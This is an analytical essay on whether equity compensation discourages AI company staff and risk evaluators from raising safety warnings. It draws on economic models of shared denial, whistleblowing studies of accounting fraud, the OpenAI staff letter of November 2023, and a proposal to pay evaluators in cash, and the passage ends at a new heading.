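Here θ is the value of the project, which is negative if the project does harm. The person's own choice is e, which is 1 for carrying on and 0 for stopping, and E is the fraction of the others who carry on. α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person's payoff depends on their own choice instead of everyone else's. Carrying on also takes effort, c. Until the end, the person feels pleasure or dread equal to a fraction s of the payoff they expect.

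Suppose θ is 10 for a good project and −10 for a bad one, α is 0.2, c is 2 and s is 0.3. The project is bad, and everyone has received the warning. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that people who deny the warning are certain the project is good, although Bénabou's full model lets them keep some doubts. They expect everyone to carry on and the payoff to be 10, so they enjoy 3 points of hope.

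If all the others have accepted the warning and stopped, a person does better to accept it too, which gives them 0 points. Denying it would give them 3 points of hope, but they would lose 2 through effort and 2 through the damage they do to their own payoff, for a total of −1.

If all the others are in denial and carry on, they cause 8 points of damage whatever this person does. Someone who accepts the warning suffers that damage plus 2.4 points of dread beforehand, a total of −10.4. Someone who denies it suffers the full 10 points of damage and loses 2 points to effort, but gains 3 points of hope instead of the dread. The total is −9, so denial is now better.

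| | Accept the warning and stop | Deny it and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| All the others stop | 0 | −1 |
| All the others carry on | −10.4 | −9 |

With these numbers, denial becomes the better choice once more than about 42% of the others carry on. The group can therefore settle into either of two states. Either everyone is realistic and each person gets 0, or everyone is in denial and each gets −9. In the second state, nobody has a reason to face the truth alone, because doing so would bring more dread and prevent only a little of the damage. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion".

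Denial spreads here because people who carry on make the bad outcome worse for others, which makes the truth more painful to know. The effect reverses when carrying on helps others. Suppose the disappointing project is still worth 2 points instead of −10. A realist is then better off the more people carry on, so the advantage of denial falls from 1.4 points when nobody else carries on to 0.92 when everyone does.

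An AI company that is building something dangerous would be in the first situation, and equity could make it worse in two ways. First, the share price depends on how the whole company acts, so one employee's choice has little effect on their own payoff. Second, larger stakes raise the amounts people hope for and dread. If both values of the project double, to 20 and −20, denial is no worse than realism when nobody else is in denial and better when anyone else is.

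The effect would be weaker if employees could sell their shares. If the project threatens only the share price, an employee who accepts the warning and sells in time gets about 0 instead of −10.4, so denial is no longer attractive. A lock-up prevents that sale, and insider trading law may prevent it even for an employee whose shares are not locked up.

Bénabou shows that beliefs can also spread from managers to their subordinates. Managers' decisions affect subordinates more than subordinates' decisions affect managers, so subordinates have more reason to share a manager's denial than the reverse. In this model, the founders' attitude to bad news would matter more than that of any ordinary shareholder. A second version of the model, in which people avoid information instead of explaining it away, gives similar results. A company could therefore have few alarming findings because nobody wanted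 to run the tests.

The model shows that shared denial is possible, but not how common it is. When presenting it, Bénabou pointed to real organisations, including NASA, where investigators partly blamed "optimistic organizational thinking" for the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Fitting the model to such cases afterwards shows little about whether it would have predicted them.

Engelmann and colleagues found that people avoid seeing bad news, which fits the role of dread in the model. They found no wishful thinking about gains, which fits badly with the model's 3 points of hope. Without those 3 points, denial is never the better choice in the example above, even when everyone else is in denial. It could be if dread were stronger or effort were less burdensome, but the model doesn't include an estimate of how strong dread is in real people.

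### Small sums and a weak replication

The driver in the mock lawsuit had $10 to bargain with, while an Anthropic employee with an average stake has about four million times as much. Autor lists the low stakes as one of the experiment's limits. He also notes that the participants were inexperienced and may have done what they thought the researchers wanted.

Some experimenters have tested whether people are more careful when they are paid more for accuracy. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, participants acted as prosecutors or defence lawyers and then predicted the court's ruling. They remained biased towards the side they had played after the role ended, even when they expected a substantial payment for being right.

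Unlike a payment for accuracy, shares in an AI company reward staff when the company releases successful models. They reward an accurate view of the danger only if that view protects the company in the long run. To reproduce this incentive, an experimenter would have to offer people a fortune for reaching a particular conclusion, which no researcher can afford. A large stake can reasonably be expected to bias people at least as much as a small one, but these experiments do not show that the bias grows in proportion to the stake. Professionals whose colleagues will check their work may also resist the bias better than students in a half-hour exercise, though Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and teachers' pay negotiators may share it.

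More seriously, the effect of timing in the lawsuit experiment has not held up well. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, pairs who knew their sides before reading settled less often, and the way they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and in the researchers' analysis the new data shifted the balance of evidence about the original result towards no effect. They still called the replication a success because the direction was the same and a tightly controlled laboratory might produce a smaller effect.

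That seems generous. Together with Spamann's contrary result, it leaves real doubt about whether learning one's side before reading the evidence makes much difference. The broader finding, that people given a side come to believe in it, is better supported, because several experiments with different cases and participants have found it. *Bribing the Self* is better evidence than the lawsuit experiment for the claim that self-deception depends on knowing about the money first.

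### Optimists who choose to hold shares

Random assignment, unlike any field study, rules out the explanation that optimists are more willing to join a company and keep its shares.

An AI company's employees can be more optimistic than the people it tried to hire, even if none of them has engaged in motivated reasoning, because optimists may be more likely to accept its offers. Suppose the company offers jobs to 100 engineers, half of whom put the chance of a disaster at 5% and half at 20%, for an average of 12.5%. If 40 of the first group and 20 of the second accept, the average among the new staff is 10%.

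The same difficulty arises with practising lawyers, who tend to predict that their own side will win but, as Spamann notes, also have some choice about which side to work for. Randomly assigning students to sides avoided this problem. The bankers in the housing study had chosen their industry too, and people who believed house prices would rise may have been more likely to build a career on them. The enthusiasm of Google's new hires fits this explanation at least as well as it fits motivated reasoning, and so does Oyer and Schaefer's calculation that equity appeals most to employees who expect the share price to rise.

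AI companies may also attract people who are more worried about AI than the average engineer. Anthropic in particular has attracted people who joined because they were worried and wanted to make the technology safer. These employees could still be less worried than they would be without their shares, and a survey comparing them with outsiders would not detect that effect.

Selection and motivated reasoning would produce different patterns over time. If optimists choose to join, staff should be less worried than outsiders from their first day, and the gap should stay roughly constant as their stakes grow. If shares change beliefs, staff should become less worried as their stakes grow, compared with similar people who saw the same evidence but were paid in cash. Part of any change might still come from what staff learned on the job or from optimistic colleagues, so the comparison group would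 need to work in the same building.

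## Stock options and whistleblowing at companies that misreported their accounts

Accounting fraud cases give more direct evidence than laboratory experiments of whether equity keeps people quiet. Some employees know that the company is overstating its profits, they own shares or options that the overstatement has made more valuable, and a lawsuit may later expose it. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied hundreds of such lawsuits and found that companies gave ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting. Among these companies, those that gave more options were less likely to have a whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the press or the public.

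### What the study compared

Call and colleagues started with shareholder class actions that alleged financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011. A Stanford University database supplied 784 cases involving 663 American companies and a combined 1,243 years of alleged violations. The researchers compared these companies with every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016).

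The researchers measured option grants to staff below the top executives as a percentage of all the company's shares. Posner (2016), who summarised the study for lawyers, gives these averages:

| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of the company |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during the violation | 2.49% |
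| Misreporting companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |

Call and colleagues then divided the misreporting companies by whether an employee had taken the matter to a regulator or the media. Companies with a whistleblower had granted options over 1.37% of their shares during the violation, and companies without one had granted 2.44%, which is 78% more. The options that staff had accumulated differed by a similar proportion, at 3.47% of the company's shares against 6.14%. (The 2.49% in the table is higher than both 1.37% and 2.44%, so it must come from a slightly different sample or period.)

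Percentages of a company don't show how much money one employee had at risk. If 2,000 ordinary employees of a $1 billion company held options over 6.14% of its shares, the average employee would have options on about $30,700 worth of shares. At 3.47%, the average would be about $17,350. If news of the fraud then cut the share price by 20%, and all the options were still worth exercising, the average employee would lose about $6,100 in the first case and $3,500 in the second.

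The difference of roughly $2,700 seems a weak reason to hide a fraud, especially for someone who already risks a year's salary by reporting it. But the few people in the finance department who know about the fraud may hold far more in options than the average employee. At Anthropic, a 20% fall in the shares from the listing price would cost the average employee $8.8 million. If options did keep people silent at the companies that misreported their accounts, AI companies have far more reason to worry.

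### Did the options cause the silence?

Call and colleagues called their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why any employee did or did not report. In a published discussion of the study, Sloan (2016) agreed that the evidence was circumstantial, found it puzzling in several respects and asked for more research to rule out other explanations. Fortune (2017) was less careful, writing that handing out options to keep employees quiet "seems to work".

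One reason for doubt is that the misreporting companies already granted more options than the comparison companies before they began to misreport (see table). The earlier difference of 0.55 percentage points was almost two-thirds of the 0.87-point gap during the violation. Most of the gap therefore reflects what kind of company gets accused of misreporting, and only the rise from 2.17% to 2.49% could be an attempt to buy silence once the misreporting had begun.

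Companies also grant options to save cash, since granting them requires no cash. A company with falling sales might both pay its staff in options and falsify its accounts, without linking the two decisions. In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that companies manipulate their reported earnings more when ordinary staff receive more options, and that neither a shortage of cash nor an overpriced share explained the link. This weakens the cash explanation, though the study examined manipulation rather than employees' silence.

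*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) found manipulation through real business decisions, such as cutting useful spending to meet a profit target, rather than through accounting adjustments. It suggests that monitors pay closer attention to financial reports when staff receive large equity grants. If so, companies with generous options might have fewer whistleblowers partly because someone else finds the problem first.

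Staff may also have believed that the share price reflected a thriving company, in which case they would have been happy to be paid in options and had nothing to report. But some employees seem to sense trouble. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, found that employees' ratings of their companies fell by 0.20 standard deviations in the years when misconduct was under way. The fall was concentrated among older employees and those in the same state as the headquarters, who may have been closer to the decisions. It was small relative to how widely ratings normally vary, and it could reflect pressure to hit targets as easily as knowledge of a fraud.

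Some of the difference in whistleblowing could also come from who the companies' customers are. Call and colleagues counted qui tam cases, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it. Hospital chains and defence contractors are much more exposed to such suits than software companies, which grant more options.

### The frauds that nobody found

The data include only frauds that led to shareholder lawsuits. If stock options kept employees quiet enough that some frauds never came out, those frauds are missing from the data, and the study understates the effect of options.

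Missing cases can also make options appear to affect whistleblowing when they don't. Suppose options make no difference to anyone's willingness to speak. If 100 companies with large option grants and 100 with small ones commit fraud, an employee reports it at 10 companies in each group. Shareholders then discover 54 of the remaining 90 frauds at the companies with large grants, but only 27 of the remaining 90 at the others.

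| | Large option grants | Small option grants |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds committed | 100 | 100 |
| Reported by an employee | 10 | 10 |
| Discovered by shareholders alone | 54 | 27 |
| Cases a researcher can see | 64 | 37 |
| Visible cases with a whistleblower | 16% | 27% |

A researcher who looked only at lawsuits could conclude that options discourage whistleblowing even if they don't. Shareholders typically sue after a sharp fall in the share price, as *When Employers Speak Up* (2026) sets out in its timeline of these lawsuits. Companies that rely heavily on options tend to be young technology firms with volatile shares, so they are probably sued more often. Some of them may have done nothing wrong, in which case their employees had nothing to report.

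*When Employers Speak Up* also distinguishes whistleblowers from confidential witnesses, employees who give details to the shareholders' lawyers after the share price has fallen. An employee who counts as silent under Call and colleagues' measure can still help prove the shareholders' case.

### Asking people who hold options

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by setting the terms of the options at random. For *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a 2020 draft, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people, mostly managers and executives, who had received options at work. Participants read about a department manager, paid mostly in options, who discovers that a superior is recording expenses as assets to inflate profits. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report it through an anonymous hotline.

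Option holders averaged 5.69 and a comparison group averaged 5.85, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scheetz and colleagues took this as support for Sloan's doubts. However, 57% of the comparison group said they had held stock options at some point, so the two groups were less different than the design required. The hotline was also internal and anonymous, and using it is a much smaller step than going to a regulator. Nobody's job or money was at stake.

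The terms of the options affected participants' willingness to report more than whether they had options at all. Average willingness was highest (6.04) when the options were already worth exercising and a quarter of them would vest the next day. It was roughly 5.4 when the options were just as valuable but none would vest for four years. Many recent hires at Anthropic are closer to the second situation, with valuable equity that they don't yet own.

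Plans to sell shares before reporting do not clearly explain the 6.04 for willingness to report. Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their shares on discovering the fraud, and most people who answered a further question knew that this would be insider trading. But those who planned to sell were no more likely to say they would report than those who did not.

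Other experiments, on shares with selling restrictions, give mixed results. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, found that restricted stock made managers more willing to report than unrestricted stock did, if a large reward was available. Without one, restricted stock could make whistleblowing systems less effective. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) reports that longer vesting went with more whistleblowing at public companies and less at private ones. If that result applied to Anthropic, its listing would have reversed the effect of longer vesting on its staff. One experiment is not enough to establish that, but it suggests that unvested shares should not be expected to have the same effect everywhere.

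### When losing a job costs less

Better evidence on the fear of dismissal comes from workplace safety. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits. Higher benefits reduce the financial loss from dismissal without making a workplace more or less dangerous, so any rise in safety complaints probably comes from people who were previously afraid to make them.

Employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator when benefits rose. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were well founded. The effect was concentrated at companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by their weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This suggests that fear of dismissal had been keeping people quiet.

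A cut in benefits seems to have the opposite effect. In 2013, North Carolina reduced its maximum unemployment benefit from about $14,000 to $7,000 per person because its unemployment fund was running out of money. Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, could not count the sexual harassment complaints that people never made, so they measured the share of filed complaints that the federal agency handling them judged to have merit. That share rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30%, relative to states that had not made the cut.

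Dahl and Knepper infer that people with weaker or less clear-cut cases had stopped coming forward. This assumes that harassment did not become more severe at the same time, but it fits the finding on safety complaints. Legal protection can also work like a financial cushion. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell substantially in American states that barred employers from firing people for whistleblowing or claiming compensation for an injury.

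The effect of personal wealth is harder to study because rich and poor employees differ in many other ways. Jiang, He and Wang found that wealthier American audit partners, the senior accountants who sign off company accounts, delivered better audits. They attribute this to greater effort and competence, which leaves little room for the possibility that savings made them braver. *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* comes closer to isolating the effect of money by comparing advisers at the same firm who lived in the same postal district. Advisers whose homes lost value later committed more misconduct. Being honest with clients and warning the public about an employer are different acts, but both can cost a person income.

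### Unvested shares and money in the bank

These findings suggest that the same grant of equity can discourage an employee from speaking up before it vests and make speaking up easier once the employee has sold the shares. Two hypothetical engineers each have $4 million in unvested shares. One has $100,000 in the bank, and the other has $6 million after selling older shares in a tender offer. Dismissal would cost each of them $4 million, so a calculation of expected losses would give the same result for both.

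After dismissal, the first engineer would keep about a fortieth of her wealth, and the second would keep 60%. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts about equally. The first engineer's loss amounts to more than five halvings and the second's to less than one, so on that assumption dismissal would hurt the first about seven times as much. Vested shares that could not yet be sold would help less than cash.

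A board that wanted staff to speak more freely could therefore do more by letting them sell shares early than by giving them new grants of the same value. This inference goes well beyond what the researchers tested. A few thousand dollars in benefits can make the difference in whether a dismissed warehouse worker can pay the rent, but nobody has followed engineers with millions of dollars to see whether they speak up more after selling shares. Cash from a sale also makes it easier to resign without saying anything.

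### When employees who own shares keep managers honest

Several later studies suggest that owning shares does not make employees more likely to stay silent. Birkhead (2024), in *Keeping them honest?*, examined large American companies between 2008 and 2019 and found that managers manipulated earnings less where most employees owned shares. He argues that employees who own part of a company watch each other more closely and receive more information about its performance, which leaves managers less room to mislead.

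Wu, Cao and Zhang (2023), in *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?*, found a similar pattern in China, where fraud fell after companies introduced employee share plans. Companies adopted the plans at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at those that had just adopted one with changes at those that had not. Shares held by ordinary employees, not executives, accounted for the fall, and the effect was larger at companies with weak governance. *From Shares to Shields* applies the same reasoning to data breaches, where one employee's small mistake can do great harm and colleagues are well placed to notice it.

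These results suggest that owning shares doesn't always make people complicit. The form and size of the holding may explain why the results differ. Birkhead cites an average employee holding of about $27,000, and employees in the plans he describes normally can't sell until they retire or leave. Someone who must keep a modest holding for twenty years has little to gain from a fraud that will probably come out before then. The average Anthropic stake is about 1,600 times the average Birkhead cites, and its owner can sell much of it within months.

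Owning shares also gives employees more reason to stop managers from cheating shareholders than to stop a company from endangering other people. An AI employee might report a colleague for leaking a model's code, because the leak would hurt the company, but say nothing about a model that is profitable and unsafe.

### Why a warning about AI is different

An accountant who sees expenses recorded as assets knows which rule the company has broken. If she reports it and the company later restates its accounts, the correction confirms that she was right. A risk evaluator who thinks a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster has no such rule to cite. A colleague may put the chance at 1%, and if no disaster follows, either of them could have been right. Researchers can't collect cases of concealed AI risk and check which companies had whistleblowers, as they can with misreported accounts, because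 there is no agreed list of cases in which the danger was real.

The harassment study suggests that this uncertainty makes silence more likely. When employees in North Carolina had more to lose by speaking up, those with less clear-cut cases seem to have stopped reporting first. Most concerns about AI risk are less clear-cut than a false entry in the accounts, so an employee may drop them under financial pressure that would not stop her from reporting a fraud. She may also wonder whether anyone would act on her report. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, observe that employees hold back partly because they doubt that regulators will investigate. That doubt is more reasonable when the company may not have broken any law.

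Van Loo (2026) points out that American law gives its strongest protection to employees who help shareholders, for example by reporting securities fraud. A warning that leads a company to delay a profitable model hurts shareholders, at least in the short run.

The motive that Call and colleagues attribute to managers also fits AI companies poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic pay nearly everyone in equity because they compete for the same few thousand people, and they would do so even if none of their models were dangerous. But equity can discourage employees from warning about risks even if nobody intended it to.

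Some concerns at AI companies resemble accounting fraud. If a company told investors that a model had passed a safety test it had actually failed, an employee could check the statement against the test results. The statement might also support the share price, so she would have the same financial reason to keep quiet as the staff in the fraud cases, with far more money at stake.

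## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023 and the pending share sale

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, while staff were waiting to sell shares at about three times the price of the previous sale. The dismissal put nearly everyone's equity at risk at once. Within three days, more than nine in ten employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman returned and the sale went ahead.

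### The sale and the dismissal

OpenAI staff had sold shares in a tender offer around April 2023, at a valuation of $27 billion. About six months later, the investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging another at more than $80 billion, according to The Information's *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares*. The figure soon settled at $86 billion. An employee whose holding was worth $1 million in April could now expect about $3.2 million for it. (Staff still held profit participation units at the time, which the press generally called shares.)

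On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Neuron Makers, *The Blip*). The board also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Brockman resigned hours later, and three senior researchers followed.

The buyers had not yet paid for the shares. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price, according to The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. That night, The Information added that the offer "appeared safe" because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. Private trading in OpenAI shares also stopped on the Friday, a week after sellers had been offering blocks at prices that valued the company at over $100 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's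 *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

The talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday. The directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch who had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman.

### The letter

Staff released their letter on Monday 20 November. More than 500 of roughly 700 employees had signed it by late morning in New York, according to *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023). The South China Morning Post later counted more than 700 signatures from a staff of about 770.

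The signers told the directors that they "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They also complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations, as PYMNTS reported. They said they might move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for everyone, if the directors stayed. The signers included Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had been the board's first choice as interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who was one of the four directors who had removed Altman.

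Anyone deciding whether to sign could easily see the connection with the share sale. Thrive was pressing ahead, assuming Altman would return, and Shontell wrote that morning that the deal was "as good as dead" without him. She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Such firms had their own investments to protect, and some investors were considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to pressure the board.

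The directors gave in late on Tuesday and agreed to Altman's return. Thrive and its partners would now buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, at the same $86 billion valuation, according to The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If current staff had sold the whole $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, although other shareholders could sell too.

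OpenAI gave employees an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to take part in the share sale, HRKatha reports. The deal was being completed in February at a valuation of $80 billion, according to a New York Times report summarised in Sumability's *OpenAI Valued at $80 Billion After Microsoft-Backed Tender Offer*. If that figure is exact rather than rounded from $86 billion, sellers got about 7% less than they had expected before the crisis.

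### How much of this was money?

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that most employees preferred working at a conventional startup, partly because its commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions. Some staff seem to agree. According to Wccftech, current and former employees told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was largely a bluff, and that they cared about their equity and the tender offer. They also thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay, but staff doubted it would match their equity, according to Best of AI's summary of the same story.

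Signers who were bluffing about leaving OpenAI were trying to restore the situation in which their shares had been valuable. Anyone who left would have given up a lot of equity, but these signers never expected to leave, so their signatures don't prove that they cared about something more than money.

Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, promised to match the cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune (2023) reported. Researchers therefore had little reason to fear for their future income, but an equivalent pay package would not replace shares they already owned and had expected to sell within weeks.

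The chance to sell shares that winter cannot alone explain why so many employees signed. At most 70 of the 770 employees did not sign. If half of the 770 had joined too recently to sell shares, at least 315 of those 385 recent hires, or 82%, would have signed with nothing to sell. Money could still have been a motive for them, because they would have cared about their unvested equity.

Money is a good explanation for why staff wanted the board to lose, but a poorer one for why almost everyone signed the letter to bring Altman back. After the first 500 signatures, one more barely changed the odds of his return, so an employee who cared only about money could have left the signing to colleagues.

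Peer pressure explains the signatures better than the share sale does. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, also recalled pressure. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not call for an independent replacement. Mowshowitz adds that a huge portion of those who did not sign had left OpenAI within six months. They may have left because they disliked its direction, but he also raises the possibility that the company froze them out.

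Equity could have strengthened this pressure. An employee who expected Altman to return and thought holdouts would be penalized had unvested equity to lose by not signing. Fear of dismissal, usually a reason to keep quiet, may have given some employees a reason to sign a letter they did not fully agree with.

### What the participants said under oath

OpenAI cofounder Elon Musk sued the company, claiming that Altman and Brockman had let its commercial arm overshadow its nonprofit mission to enrich themselves. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Several people involved in the events of November 2023 gave sworn testimony in the case.

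One of Musk's lawyers asked Sutskever whether, on the day after the dismissal, he had worried about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," he answered in his testimony of 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). His own lawyer told him not to reveal what the equity was worth. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported.

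Loyalty to Altman can't explain Sutskever's signature. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever also has an interest in how people see these events, because when he testified he still had a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

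Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots in that memo, but she too wanted Altman back. She testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board's process could not be trusted (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

For most signers, fear for the company's survival is hard to separate from fear for their shares, because a collapse would have destroyed both. But at least one person signed partly out of concern about risk. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she thought that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She was testifying for Musk's side, so she had no obvious reason to make the letter look better than it was.

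Other employees may have acted out of loyalty to Altman or to one another. Many posted the same sentence online, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman replied to several with hearts. According to Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed him, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

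The directors did little to defend their decision. On 21 November, four days after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported that nobody outside knew the reason. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. The director Helen Toner resigned less than two weeks after the dismissal, and the podcast *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* explains that she was advised to say nothing while an internal investigation continued. Staff therefore had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without examples, and many people would have backed the leader even if they had no shares.

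OpenAI had in principle prepared its staff for a decision like this one. Fortune (2023) reported that employees and investors had signed agreements stating that the company's charter, which sets out its mission, "always comes first". When executives told the board that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and so defeat its mission, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was present, said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that this was definitely not one of them. The agreements evidently left open what the mission required, and staff who wanted to keep both the company and their shares could believe they were defending the mission.

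The trial evidence also includes a 2017 diary entry in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The entry is about a founder and predates the letter by six years, so it doesn't show why hundreds of employees signed.

While planning the lab that became OpenAI, Altman emailed Musk to suggest paying its researchers partly in equity in Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran. He wrote that their financial gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build, which should eliminate some of the conflict". If OpenAI had paid its staff that way, dismissing Altman in 2023 would have threatened their jobs but not most of their wealth.

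### What the board was objecting to

The directors have never described the dismissal as a response to a specific danger. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner, in her first long account, said Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied to the board, which learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She later testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" and not any one act. McCauley also described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. News reports at the time suggested that a secret technical breakthrough called Q* had alarmed the board. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, Toner has called these reports "totally false".

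Safety was one of the subjects on which the directors thought Altman had misled them. For example, he told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* takes this account from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey. A board that can't trust its chief executive about safety reviews has a serious problem, but staff who had never heard of the incident were not ignoring it when they signed the letter.

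The letter is weak evidence that equity keeps employees quiet about risk, because nobody had shown the signers an alarming test result and asked them to overlook it. OpenAI's exit agreements and the resignations of 2024 are more directly relevant.

The letter is better evidence of how staff respond when a governance decision threatens their shares. If a board halted a dangerous model, the shares would probably fall and employees would again have an interest in reversing the decision. They might accept the halt if the directors explained the danger well, but evidence of danger is often ambiguous, which leaves room for wishful thinking. The directors would also know that their predecessors had the formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but had to reverse the decision in less than five days.

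### A forecast about Anthropic

A later commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, predicted that Anthropic would face a similar revolt if its leaders knowingly and significantly cut the value of its shares, for example by switching from "scaling as fast as possible" to "safety-constrained scaling". The commenter would not be surprised if a significant fraction of the staff then left or threatened to leave.

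The commenter argued that people who care about an employer's mission will often work for less, yet Anthropic did not seem to pay less than OpenAI for people of similar skill. The commenter inferred that safety mattered relatively little to most of Anthropic's staff, but also gave a counterargument. Anthropic recruits from a smaller pool of people who care about safety and may have to pay extra to get them, which could cancel out their willingness to work for less.

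Equal pay is weak evidence because Anthropic competes with OpenAI for staff and can't easily tell which candidates would accept less. It may therefore pay everyone enough to attract the least committed person it wants to hire, and many of the others could care a great deal about safety and still accept the same pay.

A real test of whether money drives staff would require Anthropic to delay or abandon an important model for safety reasons, at an obvious cost to shareholders. The result would be most informative if Amodei and the other founders made the decision themselves and explained it. At OpenAI, loyalty to the chief executive and concern for the shares both gave staff a reason to oppose the board. At Anthropic, staff would have a reason to accept the decision out of loyalty to the founders and a financial reason to oppose it. A revolt would therefore be much stronger evidence than the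 2023 letter that money drove staff. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Amodei instead, a staff letter supporting him would be as hard to interpret as the one at OpenAI.

To test the forecast, the delay would also have to lower Anthropic's share price by a lot. The price already swings so much that if employees stayed calm after a delay that lowered it by 3%, that would be little evidence about the forecast. After a larger fall, researchers could compare employees who had sold most of their shares with colleagues of similar seniority who had not. If the forecast is right about the motive, those who still held their shares should be more likely to sign a protest letter or threaten to leave.

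## The proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash

If shares give risk evaluators a reason to keep quiet, a company could pay them in cash instead. Adam Scholl proposed this in a short 2024 LessWrong post, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. Anthropic employees have since argued in public about whether they should hold any shares, and about half the company's staff have joined a programme for giving shares to charity.

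### Scholl's argument

Scholl notes that AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. He adds that this equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Employees responsible for raising the alarm could therefore lose huge sums by doing so. He concludes that companies could avoid this conflict of interest "simply by compensating risk evaluators in cash instead".

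The claim about who receives equity is well supported. A commenter on the post said that company leaders and safety staff have the most influence over risk evaluation, and cited job listings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as evidence that they too receive equity. The claim about share prices is more plausible for a complete stop than for a short delay. It is also less plausible for DeepMind, because its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising.

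The argument leaves out that a warning given inside the company lowers the share price only if the company acts on it. If the company ignores its evaluators, a warning does not reduce the value of their shares, though they might lose their jobs for giving it. The conflict Scholl describes is therefore strongest at companies that act on warnings, and so is the case for paying evaluators in cash.

Paying evaluators in cash would also reduce their fear of dismissal, a benefit Scholl doesn't mention. Suppose an evaluator receives $2.4 million in shares, vesting over four years, and the share price rises to two and a half times its starting level in the first year. If the company dismisses him at the end of that year, he loses $4.5 million in unvested shares. A colleague paid $600,000 a year in cash would lose $1.8 million over the remaining three years, but a rival company might well match that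 salary. A rival is much less likely to compensate the first evaluator for the $2.7 million his unvested shares had gained in value.

### Why Joe Carlsmith took the shares

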